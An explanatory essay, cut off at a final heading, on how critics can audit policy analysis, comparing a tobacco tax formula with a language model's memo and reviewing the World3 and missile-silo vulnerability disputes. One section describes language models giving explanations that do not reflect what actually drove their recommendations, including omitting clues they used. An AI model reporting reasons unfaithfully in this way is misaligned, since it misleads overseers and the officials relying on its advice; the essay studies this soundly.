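# Published models and language-model advice in policy analysis: what critics can check

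## What can be checked in a model and in a language model's advice

Policy analysts estimate what a government measure would do, usually before anyone adopts it. For decades they have done much of this work with computer models built from equations and numbers, for instance to forecast tax receipts. Officials now also consult large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer questions in ordinary language. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, an early 2025 paper from the Institute for Government, a British think tank, describes early examples. Redbox, a tool that summarises policy papers, had more than 1,000 users across two UK departments, and Singapore's officials had a chat assistant for research and generating ideas.

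A published model and a language model's advice can both be wrong, and outsiders who suspect a mistake need a way to find it and show that it matters. How well they can do this depends on what the analyst gives them. This is easiest to see when the same question is answered both ways.

### A tobacco tax, calculated

Suppose a finance ministry wants to know what it would collect next year if it raised the duty on a packet of cigarettes by £1. Two effects pull against each other. As HMRC (2010), the UK tax authority, explained in a study of cigarette demand, each packet sold brings in more tax, but the higher price means fewer packets sold, or smokers moving to products that yield less. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which makes the UK's official forecasts, describes its method in the OBR's *Tobacco duties*: it multiplies taxed consumption by the duty rate, and projects consumption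 from underlying trends, prices and incomes. A stripped-down version fits on one line:

receipts = (T + d) × Q × (1 + g) × (1 + e × k × d ÷ P)

T is today's duty per packet, d the rise, Q the number of packets sold and P the price. The ministry can look these up or choose them. Someone has to estimate the other three:

- g, the trend: how much sales would change next year with no tax rise. Take −5%, a figure made up for this example.
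- k, the pass-through: how much of the tax rise reaches the shop price. *Effect of Cigarette Price and Tax Increases on Smoking in Europe* (2026) puts it at 77%.
- e, the price elasticity: the percentage change in sales when the price goes up by 1%. In high-income countries, according to Tobacconomics (2017), estimates run from −0.2 to −0.6 and cluster around −0.4.

If a country sells 100 million packets this year at £15 each, £10 of it duty, it collects £1,000 million. (British duty in late 2025 was about £9.50 on a £15 packet.) The trend alone would reduce revenue to £950 million. Raising the duty to £11 increases the price by 77p, or 5.1%, which cuts sales by a further 2.1%. The country then collects £11 on each of about 93 million packets, or £1,024 million.

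An explicit model is a set of written equations and numbers used to calculate a result. Its input numbers, such as an elasticity, are called parameters. A critic who doubts a parameter can change it and recalculate the result. Sensitivity analysis means doing this systematically, with one input at a time or several together, to see how much the result changes.

| Input changed | Receipts next year (£m) | Gain from the tax rise (£m) |
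|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 | 74 |
| Elasticity −0.2 | 1,034 | 84 |
| Elasticity −0.6 | 1,013 | 63 |
| Elasticity −1.0 | 991 | 41 |
| Pass-through 100% | 1,017 | 67 |
| Trend −10% | 970 | 70 |

The tax rise brings in extra money in every row, but whether total receipts exceed this year's £1,000 million depends on the trend and the elasticity. A critic can also use the formula to find the elasticities at which the result changes. With the other inputs unchanged, receipts fall below this year's once the elasticity passes about −0.84, and the rise stops bringing in extra money at about −1.8. So a critic who shows that the elasticity is −0.5 and not −0.4 has found a real error, but everyone can see that it makes little difference to the result.

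A better objection to the −0.4 is that it describes how demand for tobacco responds to price, while a ministry forecasting receipts needs the response of duty-paid sales, which HMRC set out to estimate. A smoker who switches to smuggled cigarettes still smokes but pays no duty. The right figure could therefore well be larger in magnitude, and the table shows roughly what effect that would have.

Some disagreements are about what the formula contains, such as its lack of separate terms for smuggling, shopping abroad and vaping. Leaving them out is a structural assumption, meaning a choice about which quantities a model contains and how they affect one another, and a critic has to rewrite the equation to challenge it. Christopher Snowdon made this type of challenge in *Legal cigarette sales down by 52% as black market booms*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think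 tank. Using HMRC's sales data and its method for converting rolling tobacco into cigarettes, Snowdon found that legal sales fell from 40.6 billion cigarettes in 2021 to 19.8 billion in 2025. The number of smokers fell much less, so Snowdon concluded that the black market must have grown enormously. That may be right, but starting in 2021 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The OBR reports that pandemic travel restrictions had pushed legal sales up by reducing cross-border shopping, and it attributes part of the later fall to the end of that effect and to vapes and heated tobacco. Since November 2022 it has cut its forecast of 2027–28 receipts by £2.7 billion for these reasons. Readers can check both arguments against the same figures.

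An analysis is auditable when an outsider can do this: find an assumption, change it and see what happens to the conclusion.

### The same question, answered in a memo

Suppose instead that an official asks a language model the question and gets a two-page memo recommending the £1 rise. The memo gives three reasons: smokers respond only weakly to price, with an elasticity of about −0.4; earlier rises increased revenue; and better enforcement can contain smuggling. This advice could be sound, and in some ways it is easier to criticise than the formula, because it requires no algebra and mentions smuggling, which the formula omits.

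A critic can and should check each claim against the evidence. Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, warn that errors, including invented sources and figures, are hard to spot in fluent and confident text. The Institute for Government also warns that a draft may implicitly rank some political principles above others, such as revenue above public health, and that an official who fails to notice will pass that ranking on to the minister.

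Beyond checking claims, things get harder. People often ask for "transparency" as if it were one thing, but a critic may want any of four:

1. To read the assumptions. The formula displays the ones it uses, though not the ones it leaves out. UK government guidance, the Government Analysis Function's *AQuA Book* (2025), asks analysts to keep an assumptions log that records each assumption, its effect, its reliability and who signed it off. The memo gives some assumptions in prose, and a reader has no way to tell whether the list is complete.
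2. To rerun the calculation. Anyone with a spreadsheet will get £1,024 million. A language model, as Fourie and colleagues note, need not give the same output twice for the same input. This is less damning than it sounds, because the Government Analysis Function accepts methods with randomness in them as long as repeated runs give the results one would expect. A critic could ask a hundred times and count the recommendations, provided that the exact question and the same version of the model are still available.
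3. To change one input. In the formula, −1.0 replaces −0.4 and the answer follows. No rule in the memo connects the −0.4 to the recommendation. The critic can put the question again with −1.0 written into it, and the model may now advise against the rise, or may advise the same thing on other grounds. That is informative about how the model responds to the new question. It leaves open whether the −0.4 did any work in the original memo.
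4. To know that the published reasoning is what produced the result. For the formula this holds by construction, since the equation is the calculation. The assurance covers only the number, however. A minister who had decided on the rise months earlier could still publish the formula as the reason. With the memo, the doubt already arises for the recommendation itself, because of how language models work.

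### How a language model arrives at a recommendation

A language model is a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on learned numbers called weights. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which compared models' reasoning with the official rationales for Romanian bills, included models with 8 billion to 400 billion weights. No single weight represents smokers' response to price, so a critic cannot look that number up and replace it.

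Training sets the model's weights, and Fourie and colleagues describe it in three broad stages. Developers first train the model to predict words across an enormous body of text, then train it on smaller sets of examples for particular tasks, and finally adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements.

The software splits the official's question into tokens, which are common word fragments or symbols, and turns them into lists of numbers. The model uses these numbers and its weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the reply is complete.

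Most leading models now write a chain of thought, in which they try approaches and check intermediate results, before writing the final answer. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the chain of thought can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Armin Ronacher, a software developer, notes that in gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with freely downloadable weights, the chain of thought can be seen to be the same sort of text as the answer, with special markers around it. The memo's reasons are separate from the chain of thought, since the model writes them as part of the final answer.

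The reasons a language model gives for a recommendation, or the chain of thought behind them, are faithful to the degree that they report what actually influenced the recommendation. In the standard definition, which comes from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) and is quoted in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a faithful account "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". An account can fail by including reasons that played no part, or by omitting something that did. Faithfulness is separate from correctness. A model might rely on a badly wrong elasticity and report this faithfully, and a critic could then correct the elasticity.

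Nothing in the process guarantees faithfulness. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, writes the two stages as two random draws:

chain ~ p( · | question)

answer ~ p( · | question, chain)

The problem is that the model calculates its answer directly from the question as well as from the chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls reasoning faithful when the question influences the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when that influence bypasses it. If the official's question mentioned that the minister had already promised the rise, the model could recommend the rise because of the promise but write two pages about elasticities. A critic who refuted the claims about elasticities would then not have addressed the actual basis for the recommendation.

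The usual training does little to stop a language model from giving a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer. Training to predict text rewards plausible prose, and training on human preferences rewards answers that people like. Neither directly checks an explanation against the calculation it is supposed to describe. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has said that there is no specific reason why a reported chain of thought must match the true process, and in its experiments models often did not mention planted clues that they had used. Researchers have begun to add training aimed directly at faithful explanations, with uncertain results.

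*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, reports that a model's chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, and that models often go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. This probably matters for policy advice, because a model is unlikely to reach £1,024 million without doing the sum somewhere, and critics can check the sum, whereas it could answer "Raise the duty" without any working.

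Critics may not be able to see the chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for developers who use Claude, states that no setting returns the raw text. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, but on newer models summaries are off by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, in which developers receive only the final output unless they turn summaries on. An outsider who obtains everything the official could see may therefore have only the memo and a summary of a chain of thought that may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer.

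### Three views, and what divides them

Some people argue that real criticism needs published equations. They point to cases such as the dispute over World3, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), and some add that open criticism cured an earlier tendency to rely on models' output more than the evidence warranted. The tobacco example supports their view so far, because a critic can use the formula, but not the memo, to show how much an error matters.

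Sceptics reply that published models were never as open as they seemed, and tobacco duty also provides some evidence for this. After its March 2025 forecast, the OBR released *Supplementary forecast information on tobacco and vaping duty elasticities* in response to a request for more detail. ASH (2024), an anti-smoking campaign group, complained that HMRC had not revised its own estimates since 2015, so a parameter can be open to dispute for years without anyone updating it. The Government Analysis Function says only that departments "may choose" to open their models to the public, and its definition of a "black box" covers proprietary models as well as AI.

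The Institute for Government thinks that checking a model's work is similar to checking another official's, and nobody has ever been able to inspect the calculation inside an official's head. Critics can also test a model from outside. One method, described in *Position*, is to change the factor in the question that the chain of thought treated as decisive, then see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Analysts can also give the language model a smaller job. In *Separating Diagnosis from Control* (2026), a framework for simulating policies such as elderly care, the language model assesses the situation but does not set the policy directly, which is meant to keep the adjustments auditable.

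Much of the disagreement depends on whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones and whether critics can get the record. If the stated reasons are reliably the real ones, a critic can attack a memo's reasons knowing that the recommendation depends on them, and the case for insisting on equations is much weaker. If they are not, critics need methods that don't rely on the model's account of itself. The record for a formula consists of the equations, the data and the parameter values. For a memo, it consists of the official's exact question, any accompanying documents, the model version and the chain of thought, which may never have left the company's servers in readable form.

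## The case for published equations: the dispute over World3

In March 1972 four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, published *The Limits to Growth*. They warned general readers that growth in population and industry, if it continued unchanged, would probably end in a sudden decline within a hundred years. They based the warning on World3, an explicit model of the whole world. Over the next two decades critics changed assumptions in the model that they thought were wrong and got very different projections.

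The modellers said they wanted scrutiny. According to MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, they argued that putting their assumptions into mathematical form left them "open to inspection and criticism by all". But their 1972 book did not include the equations. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, reports that the full technical description took more than two and a half years to appear. It came out in 1974, although the team had shown drafts to a few groups of critics before then. Because the team did not publicly explain the delay, critics could accuse it of revising the model to head off objections.

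### How World3 works

World3 grew out of the work of Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer who had developed a modeling method called system dynamics. Its models consist of stocks, such as people or machines, and the flows that fill and drain them. The size of one stock can affect the flows into and out of another. In 1970 Forrester offered the method to the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, industrialists and officials worried about global problems. In 1971 he published an initial model of the world, World2, with its equations. Dennis Meadows, a former student of his, led the team that expanded it into World3.

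Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, counts about 150 equations in World3 and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. They cover five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. For each stock, the program repeats one step from 1900 to 2100:

stock next = stock now + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Two loops make the simulated world grow. More people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which are used to build new factories. Other loops hold growth back, but several act after a delay. Pollution, for instance, does its damage years after industry produces it. Population and industry can therefore grow past what land and resources will support, and then fall. The modellers called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

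In the "standard run", which keeps the relationships of 1900 to 1970 unchanged, resource depletion ends growth. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) reports that extraction takes up 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the resources are gone. The share then rises steeply, to 60% when a quarter of the resources are left. *Simulation Models of Economic, Demographic, and Environmental Interactions* (Sanderson, 1992) explains that capital goes to extraction first, so less and less remains for making goods and replacing worn-out machines. Industry shrinks in the first half of the twenty-first century. Food and medical care decline with it, and eventually the death rate rises enough for the population to fall.

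The modellers also tried doubling the initial stock of resources. Industry then grew for longer and produced more pollution. In World3, as pollution builds up, nature removes it less effectively. Pollution also reduces harvests, which leads to more investment per hectare and so to still more pollution. The collapse in this run came a few decades later than in the standard run and was harsher.

The equations also contain choices that a summary would probably leave out. Hayes rebuilt World3 by translating the published code line by line. He found that the modellers had calculated life expectancy by multiplying together the effects of food, health services, pollution and crowding, and had limited the result to between 20 and 80 years. Because the model multiplies these effects, a total loss of health services pushes life expectancy down to the minimum, whereas adding them would mean losing only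 one benefit. Hayes doesn't claim that either version is correct, but the choice could have large effects, and anyone with the code can test it.

### One assumption, worked by hand

The 1972 book did give its readers one calculation that they could redo themselves. Suppose the known reserves of a metal would last s years at today's rate of use. If use grows at a rate r, then over T years people will use (e^(rT) − 1) ÷ r times what they use in a year now. The reserves run out when this equals s, which gives:

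T = ln(rs + 1) ÷ r

The book's example is chromium, with reserves worth 420 years at current use and use growing by 2.6% a year. Here rs + 1 is 11.92, its natural logarithm is 2.48, and dividing by 0.026 gives about 95 years. The authors also did the sum with five times the reserves and got about 154 years. A critic can try other numbers:

| Input changed | Years until chromium runs out |
|---|---|
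| None | 95 |
| Reserves doubled | 120 |
| Reserves five times as large | 154 |
| Growth in use halved, to 1.3% | 144 |
| No growth in use | 420 |
| Use falls by 0.24% a year | Never |

Raising the estimate of reserves delays depletion surprisingly little, though the estimate is the obvious thing to attack because mining companies keep finding more. Each doubling of the reserves adds at most 27 years, the time it takes for use to double. Halving the growth rate of use delays depletion almost as much as multiplying the reserves by five.

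The formula is a better target for criticism. It assumes that people use chromium at an ever faster rate until the last tonne is gone, without the price rising or anyone recycling it or switching to another metal. If scarcity made use decline by even a quarter of a percent a year, the reserves would never run out. So the disagreement is mostly about how people respond to scarcity rather than geology.

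World3 treats resources as a single pool instead of repeating this calculation for each metal. In the standard run, the pool would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. In the public argument, as Turner shows, some critics quoted the published table's column based on known reserves and ignored the column based on larger ones. Many also accused the book of predicting collapse before 2000, which anyone with a copy can see is false. Publishing the numbers therefore helped the modellers rebut false claims as well as exposing them to criticism.

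### Nordhaus against Forrester

The economist William Nordhaus made the best-known early attack in *World dynamics* (1973), which criticized World2. He explained in an interview for Oltmans's *On Growth* (1974) that World2 was the only one of the models that its makers had made generally available.

Nordhaus had three main objections. Forrester assumed that population growth rises with affluence, whereas almost every empirical study had found that it falls. Forrester allowed for no technical progress, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5% to 3% a year for a century. And when resources ran short in World2, prices didn't rise and people didn't use less of them. To test how much the first objection mattered, Nordhaus built a simplified version of the model. With zero or slightly negative population growth, it produced more affluence than the world had ever seen.

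Forrester and two colleagues replied to Nordhaus in *The debate on World dynamics* (1974). Ugo Bardi, a chemist and a firm defender of the MIT models, quotes from the exchange in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018). Nordhaus had taken a single equation from World2, plotted how population responded to rising consumption while food, crowding and pollution stayed constant, and compared the curve with figures from real countries, where all three were changing. When Forrester ran the complete model, the relationship between income and birth rates roughly matched the data.

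Forrester seems to have been right about this, since one equation from an interacting set should not be expected to match data in which everything else is also changing. However, a rough match in shape only weakly supports the model, and the rerun does not address its lack of technical progress and prices. Still, because the equations were published, Nordhaus could state exactly which relationship he thought was wrong, and Forrester could show by calculation, without relying on anyone's trust, that the comparison was unfair.

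Fewer people probably saw the reply than the attack. Nordhaus wrote in the *Economic Journal*, while Forrester's answer appeared in *Policy Sciences*, which economists were less likely to read. Bardi's Resilience article states that the *Economic Journal* refused to print the reply, but the book excerpt below it says only that a refusal is probable and that there is no record of Forrester asking the journal to publish it.

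### What the Sussex group found in a draft

A team at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit could see more of World3 itself, because the modellers gave it a draft of the technical description. Its critique, *Models of Doom* (1973), examined the model sector by sector. According to Hecox, the team objected in the pollution chapter that World3 combined all the world's pollutants into a single variable, drawing attention away from urgent local problems that could still be solved. In other chapters, it reworked the resource sector with more optimistic assumptions and objected that nobody in the model learns or adapts.

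*The Limits to Growth* had told the public that even the most optimistic estimates of technology did not postpone the collapse beyond 2100. But in a passage from the draft that the Sussex group published and Sanderson reproduces, the modellers admitted that one could pick parameters that let population and capital grow through 2100. They added that finite limits would force a decline later, which is true of World3 by construction, since even a constant population eventually uses up its fixed stock of resources. The critics knew from the draft how heavily the date depended on the parameters, which readers of the popular book had no way of knowing.

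The modellers replied in the same volume. Their general defence was that the graphs showed tendencies, not predictions for particular years, and that World3, though imperfect, was the most useful model available for such long-range problems. Forrester was less patient. He told Oltmans that the reviews reminded him of those the psychologist B. F. Skinner had blamed on misunderstanding.

MacNeil, who has recently taken the modellers' side, argues that the Sussex group demanded precise data from MIT but took future technical progress on faith. This criticism has some merit, because nobody in 1973 could measure the progress of the next century. But leaving progress out is also a guess about the future, and it fits the past less well than assuming some progress.

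### Three changes of 10%, and a million runs

In 1976 P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh published a sensitivity analysis of World3. Changing three parameters by 10% each in 1975 averted the collapse of the world's population in the model. The parameters were the capital that industry needs per unit of output, the share of industrial output that people consume, and how long industrial capital lasts. Two other critics, Austin and Cottler, argued in 1977 that the output of a model this sensitive is of "little practical interest". Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros (2019) reproduced some of Vermeulen and de Jongh's results in *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model*.

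Changes of 10% sound tiny, but these three all act on the same thing, the growth of industrial capital:

growth = share of output reinvested ÷ capital per unit of output − 1 ÷ lifetime of capital

Suppose, for illustration, that people consume 43% of industrial output, 22% goes into farms and services, and industry reinvests the other 35%. If capital is worth three years of output and lasts 14 years, it grows by about 4.5% a year. If consumption and the capital needed per unit of output are both 10% higher, and the lifetime is 10% shorter, growth drops to about 1.4%. The critics probably averted the collapse with changes in this direction. If so, they did it by removing most of the industrial growth, which is close to what the book recommended, and the finding is less embarrassing for the modellers than it looks. It still undermines any confidence about whether the collapse comes before 2100.

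Heath and colleagues extended the test by rewriting World3 from the 1974 code and running it a million times, each time drawing the inputs at random from ranges based on the modellers' published data. The standard deviation for population reached about 1.5 billion, against a peak of roughly 7 billion in the standard run. Yet in more than 95% of the runs the curves had almost the same shape, and runs without a sharp downturn were rare.

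These two results are compatible. Vermeulen and de Jongh chose changes that reinforced one another, and such combinations are rare in random draws, where each parameter varies independently. The second result also depends on ranges that Heath and colleagues had to guess where data were thin. More importantly, all million runs used the same equations, so the structural assumptions never varied. The equations include no renewable resources, and Heath and colleagues acknowledge that this omission makes some kind of collapse nearly certain.

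### How Nordhaus reversed the result

Nordhaus went after those structural assumptions when the modellers updated their book in 1992. Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, identified four conditions, all present in World3, any one of which guarantees stagnation or decline if technology does not improve:

1. Production cannot do without a natural resource that is running out.
2. Food production cannot do without land, and the amount of land is fixed.
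3. Population grows whenever incomes rise, until people are back at subsistence. If an essential resource is also running out, the population eventually dies out.
4. Pollution rises in step with output, and there is a level beyond which it is catastrophic.

This explains why the modellers' sensitivity runs always seemed to confirm their conclusion. They doubled the resources or the harvests, but if one of these conditions holds, doubling only postpones the collapse. Their most optimistic run on technology, which Turner describes, combined practically unlimited resources with 75% recycling, doubled crop yields and a cut in pollution to a quarter of its 1970 rate. Each of these is a one-time improvement that growth eventually overtakes.

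Nordhaus then asked how much continuing progress would be enough. In a simplified economy, labour accounts for 60% of output, capital for 20%, and land and natural resources for 10% each. Population grows by 1% a year. Land and resources don't grow with it, which holds income per person back by their combined share, 0.2 × 1%. The use of resources also falls by 0.5% a year as they deplete, which costs another 0.1 × 0.5%. For income per person to rise, technology therefore has to improve by more than:

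0.2 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.25% a year

The historical rate in developed countries has been 1% to 2%. In this model, living standards decline forever if progress is just below the threshold and rise forever if it is just above.

The argument is clear, but Nordhaus made the reversal look easier than it was. Besides adding technical progress, Nordhaus used a standard production formula in which other inputs can always substitute for a scarce one, so neither land nor resources are essential. This removes the first two conditions by assumption. The calculation also leaves out pollution. Its resource use falls each year by a fixed fraction of what remains, as in the last row of the chromium table, where the metal never runs out. Nordhaus therefore assumed the adaptation that the modellers had mostly left out when they built in scarcity.

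Nordhaus more or less acknowledged this. He wrote that the dispute was ultimately empirical, and that critics would have gone too far if they had called the pessimistic scenario impossible. He also praised the 1974 technical description as far more careful than most.

### Checks against later data

World3 produces figures for every year, so researchers can compare them with what happened. Turner compared three of the original runs with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best, with a typical error below 20% for everything except the death rate. The runs that assumed better technology or a deliberately stabilised world showed much more food and services than people actually had. The close match for population was partly luck, because errors in the birth rate and the death rate cancelled out.

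The fit was least convincing for resource depletion, which matters most because it triggers the collapse in the standard run. Nobody knows how large the original stock of resources was. Turner used a high and a low estimate of the world's fuel supplies, which implied that 91% or 76% of resources remained in 2000. Even the low figure was somewhat above the standard run. With data up to about 2017, Heath and colleagues also found that remaining resources were well above the standard run's path.

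Turner argued that a serious flaw in such an interconnected model would spoil the other outputs too, so the good overall match is some evidence that the model is sound. Heath and colleagues were not persuaded, pointing out that a simple exponential curve would also have matched population and industrial output so far. Their point is stronger, because the economy was still growing in 2000 in every run, and three decades of growth does little to distinguish a model in which the economy later collapses from one in which it doesn't.

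A later comparison had the same problem. In the Harvard thesis *Update to Limits to Growth*, Branderhorst (2020), who has since published as Gaya Herrington, compared four runs of the 2004 version with data available in 2019. The original standard run was no longer among the closest matches. The two closest were the run with doubled resources, which ends in a steep decline caused by pollution, and the run with comprehensive technology, which has a moderate decline. Branderhorst called the overall match a testament to World3's accuracy. But all four runs were close to the data, including the one in which welfare stays high, and they mostly diverge after 2020, so Branderhorst warned that a few more years of data could overturn the ranking.

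### What publication settled

Each side used the equations to show things it could not have shown by argument alone. The critics showed that the collapse depended on leaving out continuing technical progress and most substitution, and Nordhaus could say how much progress would reverse it. The modellers and their defenders showed that the 1973 comparison of birth rates was unfair, that the book had not predicted collapse by 2000, and that ordinary errors in the inputs usually leave the shape of the curves intact.

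The published equations were less useful for working out what the quantities meant. In the 1992 update the modellers proposed limiting industrial output to $350 per person, which they said would provide the material comforts of Europe. Nordhaus took this as income and calculated that it was too low by a factor of 58. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars, but by Nordhaus's reckoning it was still too low by a factor of 11. Even twenty years into the dispute, Nordhaus had to get the updated equations from a computer program that the modellers supplied, because their published writings did not describe them.

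The criticism did not lead to a better world model either. Forrester had asked opponents to publish rival models in the same detail, and the MIT team hoped that others would test and improve World3. Sanderson found that almost nobody did. By 1973 modellers knew that World3 could produce growth or collapse depending on numbers that nobody had, so there seemed little point in refining it. Those numbers would have to come from outside the model, from measurements of how quickly technology improves relative to the drag from land and resources, how birth rates respond to rising incomes, and how far labour and capital can replace what runs out.

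## The case for published equations: missile silos and tariffs recalculated

Reproducing World3's results takes a computer, but governments have also relied on calculations short enough to redo by hand. Outsiders redid two of them: an estimate of how many American missiles a Soviet attack could destroy, and the formula behind the tariffs President Trump announced in April 2025.

### The window of vulnerability

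In the late 1970s the United States kept 1,000 Minuteman intercontinental missiles in concrete silos. The Soviet Union was fitting its own missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and in the autumn of 1977 it began testing better guidance. Many American strategists concluded that a surprise attack could soon destroy most of the Minuteman force. They expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until the United States had new missiles in the mid or late 1980s, and they called this period the window of vulnerability (Podvig, 2008, *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn’t*).

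The claim depended on four inputs:

- Accuracy. Analysts measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the average point of impact within which half of the warheads fall. A smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.
- Yield, the explosive power of each warhead.
- Hardness, the pressure from the blast that a silo can withstand, in pounds per square inch (psi).
- Reliability, the share of missiles that work.

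Yield and hardness together determine the lethal radius R, the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo. It varies with the cube root of yield divided by hardness. The standard formula for the chance that one working warhead destroys one silo is then:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R ÷ CEP)²)

If R equals the CEP, then by definition half of the warheads land within R of the silo. If R is twice the CEP, only one in sixteen misses by more than R, and P is 94%. Halving the CEP helps an attacker as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, which is why the argument was mostly about accuracy. Glasser (1986), in *Nuclear Pre-emption and Crisis Stability, 1985-1990*, gives an equivalent formula. He notes that analysts call this the "cookie cutter" approach, because it treats every silo inside the radius as destroyed and any outside it as unharmed.

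For n warheads aimed at the same silo, each with reliability r, the chance of destroying it is:

1 − (1 − r × P)^n

Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, an article for *Scientific American*, applied this method to the SS-19, one of the most accurate Soviet missiles. They used a CEP of 250 metres, a yield of 550 kilotons and silos that could withstand 2,000 psi, which gives a lethal radius of roughly 300 metres. The results follow in three lines:

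One warhead: 1 − 0.5^(1.2²) = 63%

Two warheads: 1 − (1 − 0.63)² = 86%

Two warheads, 75% reliable: 1 − (1 − 0.75 × 0.63)² = 72%

The second line implies that 2,000 Soviet warheads could destroy nearly 90% of the Minuteman force, but it assumes that every missile works. Bunn and Tsipis complained that figures like this had circulated widely. The third line agrees with the 70% to 75% that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff were citing at the time.

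### What happens when the attack goes worse than planned

Bunn and Tsipis then asked how far each input might turn out worse for the attacker than expected.

| What goes worse than expected | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% |
| CEP 10% larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Effective yield 25% lower | 66% |
| Silos 20% harder | 68% |
| Warheads interfere with one another | 65% |
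| All of these together | 45% |

They had reasons for each change. Most Soviet test flights covered 6,500 kilometres, while many wartime flights would cover nearly 10,000, so the accuracy seen in tests might not hold. Reliability would depend on several hundred people doing their jobs during the launch of a nuclear war. The United States and the Soviet Union had last tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in the early 1960s, when the hardest targets they were concerned with were about a tenth as strong as a modern silo, so they had few measurements of blast at the pressures a modern silo could withstand. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so even American estimates of the strength of American silos came from theory and from scale models tested with chemical explosives.

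The least familiar item is interference between warheads, which strategists called fratricide. The first explosion over a silo lifts thousands of tons of dust and debris into the air. A second warhead arrives at about six kilometres a second, fast enough for a particle weighing a few grams to destroy it. Bunn and Tsipis assumed that the second wave came ten minutes after the first, lost 5% of its warheads to the debris, and had twice the usual re-entry error. Their result implies that the second warhead's CEP grows by about a quarter.

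The first four changes together lower the figure from 72% to about 52%, and interference takes it to 45%, which anyone can check with the formula. The combined drop is large because the effects multiply. No single change matters very much, so an analyst who tried them one at a time might think the 72% fairly solid.

By redoing the calculation, a reader can also find a misprint without writing to Bunn or Tsipis. In the text of the article, the yield is 25% lower and the silos are 20% harder, but the caption to the table of combined results gives 10% lower and 25% harder. The values in the text reproduce the 45%, while those in the caption give about 48%, so the caption is almost certainly wrong.

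The 45% figure leaves out one kind of error. Most errors vary randomly between warheads, so they average out over an attack with 2,000 warheads. But a mistake in the gravity map, or an unexpected wind over a missile field, pushes many warheads off target in the same direction, so it doesn't average out. A shared error of under 100 metres makes almost no difference, but one of about 280 metres, combined with the other factors, would reduce the share of silos destroyed to 31%.

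Treating 45% as the expected result would be unfair, since all five things are unlikely to go wrong at once and some might go better than planned. Bunn and Tsipis instead concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50% and 90% of the force, and that quoting a figure to two digits without a range was "grotesquely misleading". The formula gives 89%, close to the top of their range, if the first four changes all favour the attacker by the same percentages and the warheads don't interfere with one another.

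### Cautious for the defender, reckless for the attacker

The usual figures were high partly because planners were being careful. An American official who did not know how accurate Soviet missiles were had good reason to assume they were very accurate, because underestimating them could be disastrous. Bunn and Tsipis accepted this but objected to using the same number to predict what Soviet leaders would do. A Soviet planner, also unsure of the missiles' accuracy, would have to consider the worst plausible outcome too, which for an attacker is that the missiles miss. The defender's cautious estimate therefore describes a nearly flawless attack, which only a very reckless attacker would count on.

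The 1,000 Minuteman missiles carried 2,100 warheads. About 590 would survive an attack that destroyed 72% of the silos, and about 1,150 would survive if it destroyed 45%. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that in a third wave the Soviet Union would use another 1,000 warheads to destroy only 250 American ones.

The best-known argument for worrying anyway came from Paul Nitze, a former senior defence official. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, breaks it into three steps. First, a Soviet attack on the silos would succeed while using only a small part of the Soviet force. Second, the president would hesitate to retaliate because the Soviet Union could still destroy American cities. Third, because both governments could foresee this, the Soviet Union could extract concessions in a crisis without firing anything. Opponents such as the physicist Richard Garwin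 and the arms negotiator Paul Warnke rejected the first step. They also rejected the second, because no Soviet leader could assume that the United States would not strike back with its submarines and bombers.

Critics can use the formula to test only the first step. P does not measure whether a president would retaliate, so someone who accepted the 45% could still agree with the rest of Nitze's argument, though the threat would be less convincing. Bunn and Tsipis addressed the second step with separate arguments, including an estimate that such an attack would cause 20 to 40 million civilian casualties, which makes American restraint hard to imagine.

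A better argument for caution was that missiles take years to build. A government deciding in 1980 what to deploy in 1988 needed to know what Soviet missiles would be able to do by then. Bunn and Tsipis noted that accuracy had been doubling about every seven years. They calculated that with the CEP cut in half, two warheads per silo would destroy more than 80% of the force even if everything else went badly, because small uncertainties stop mattering when a missile is much more accurate than it needs to be.

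### The input that outsiders could not check

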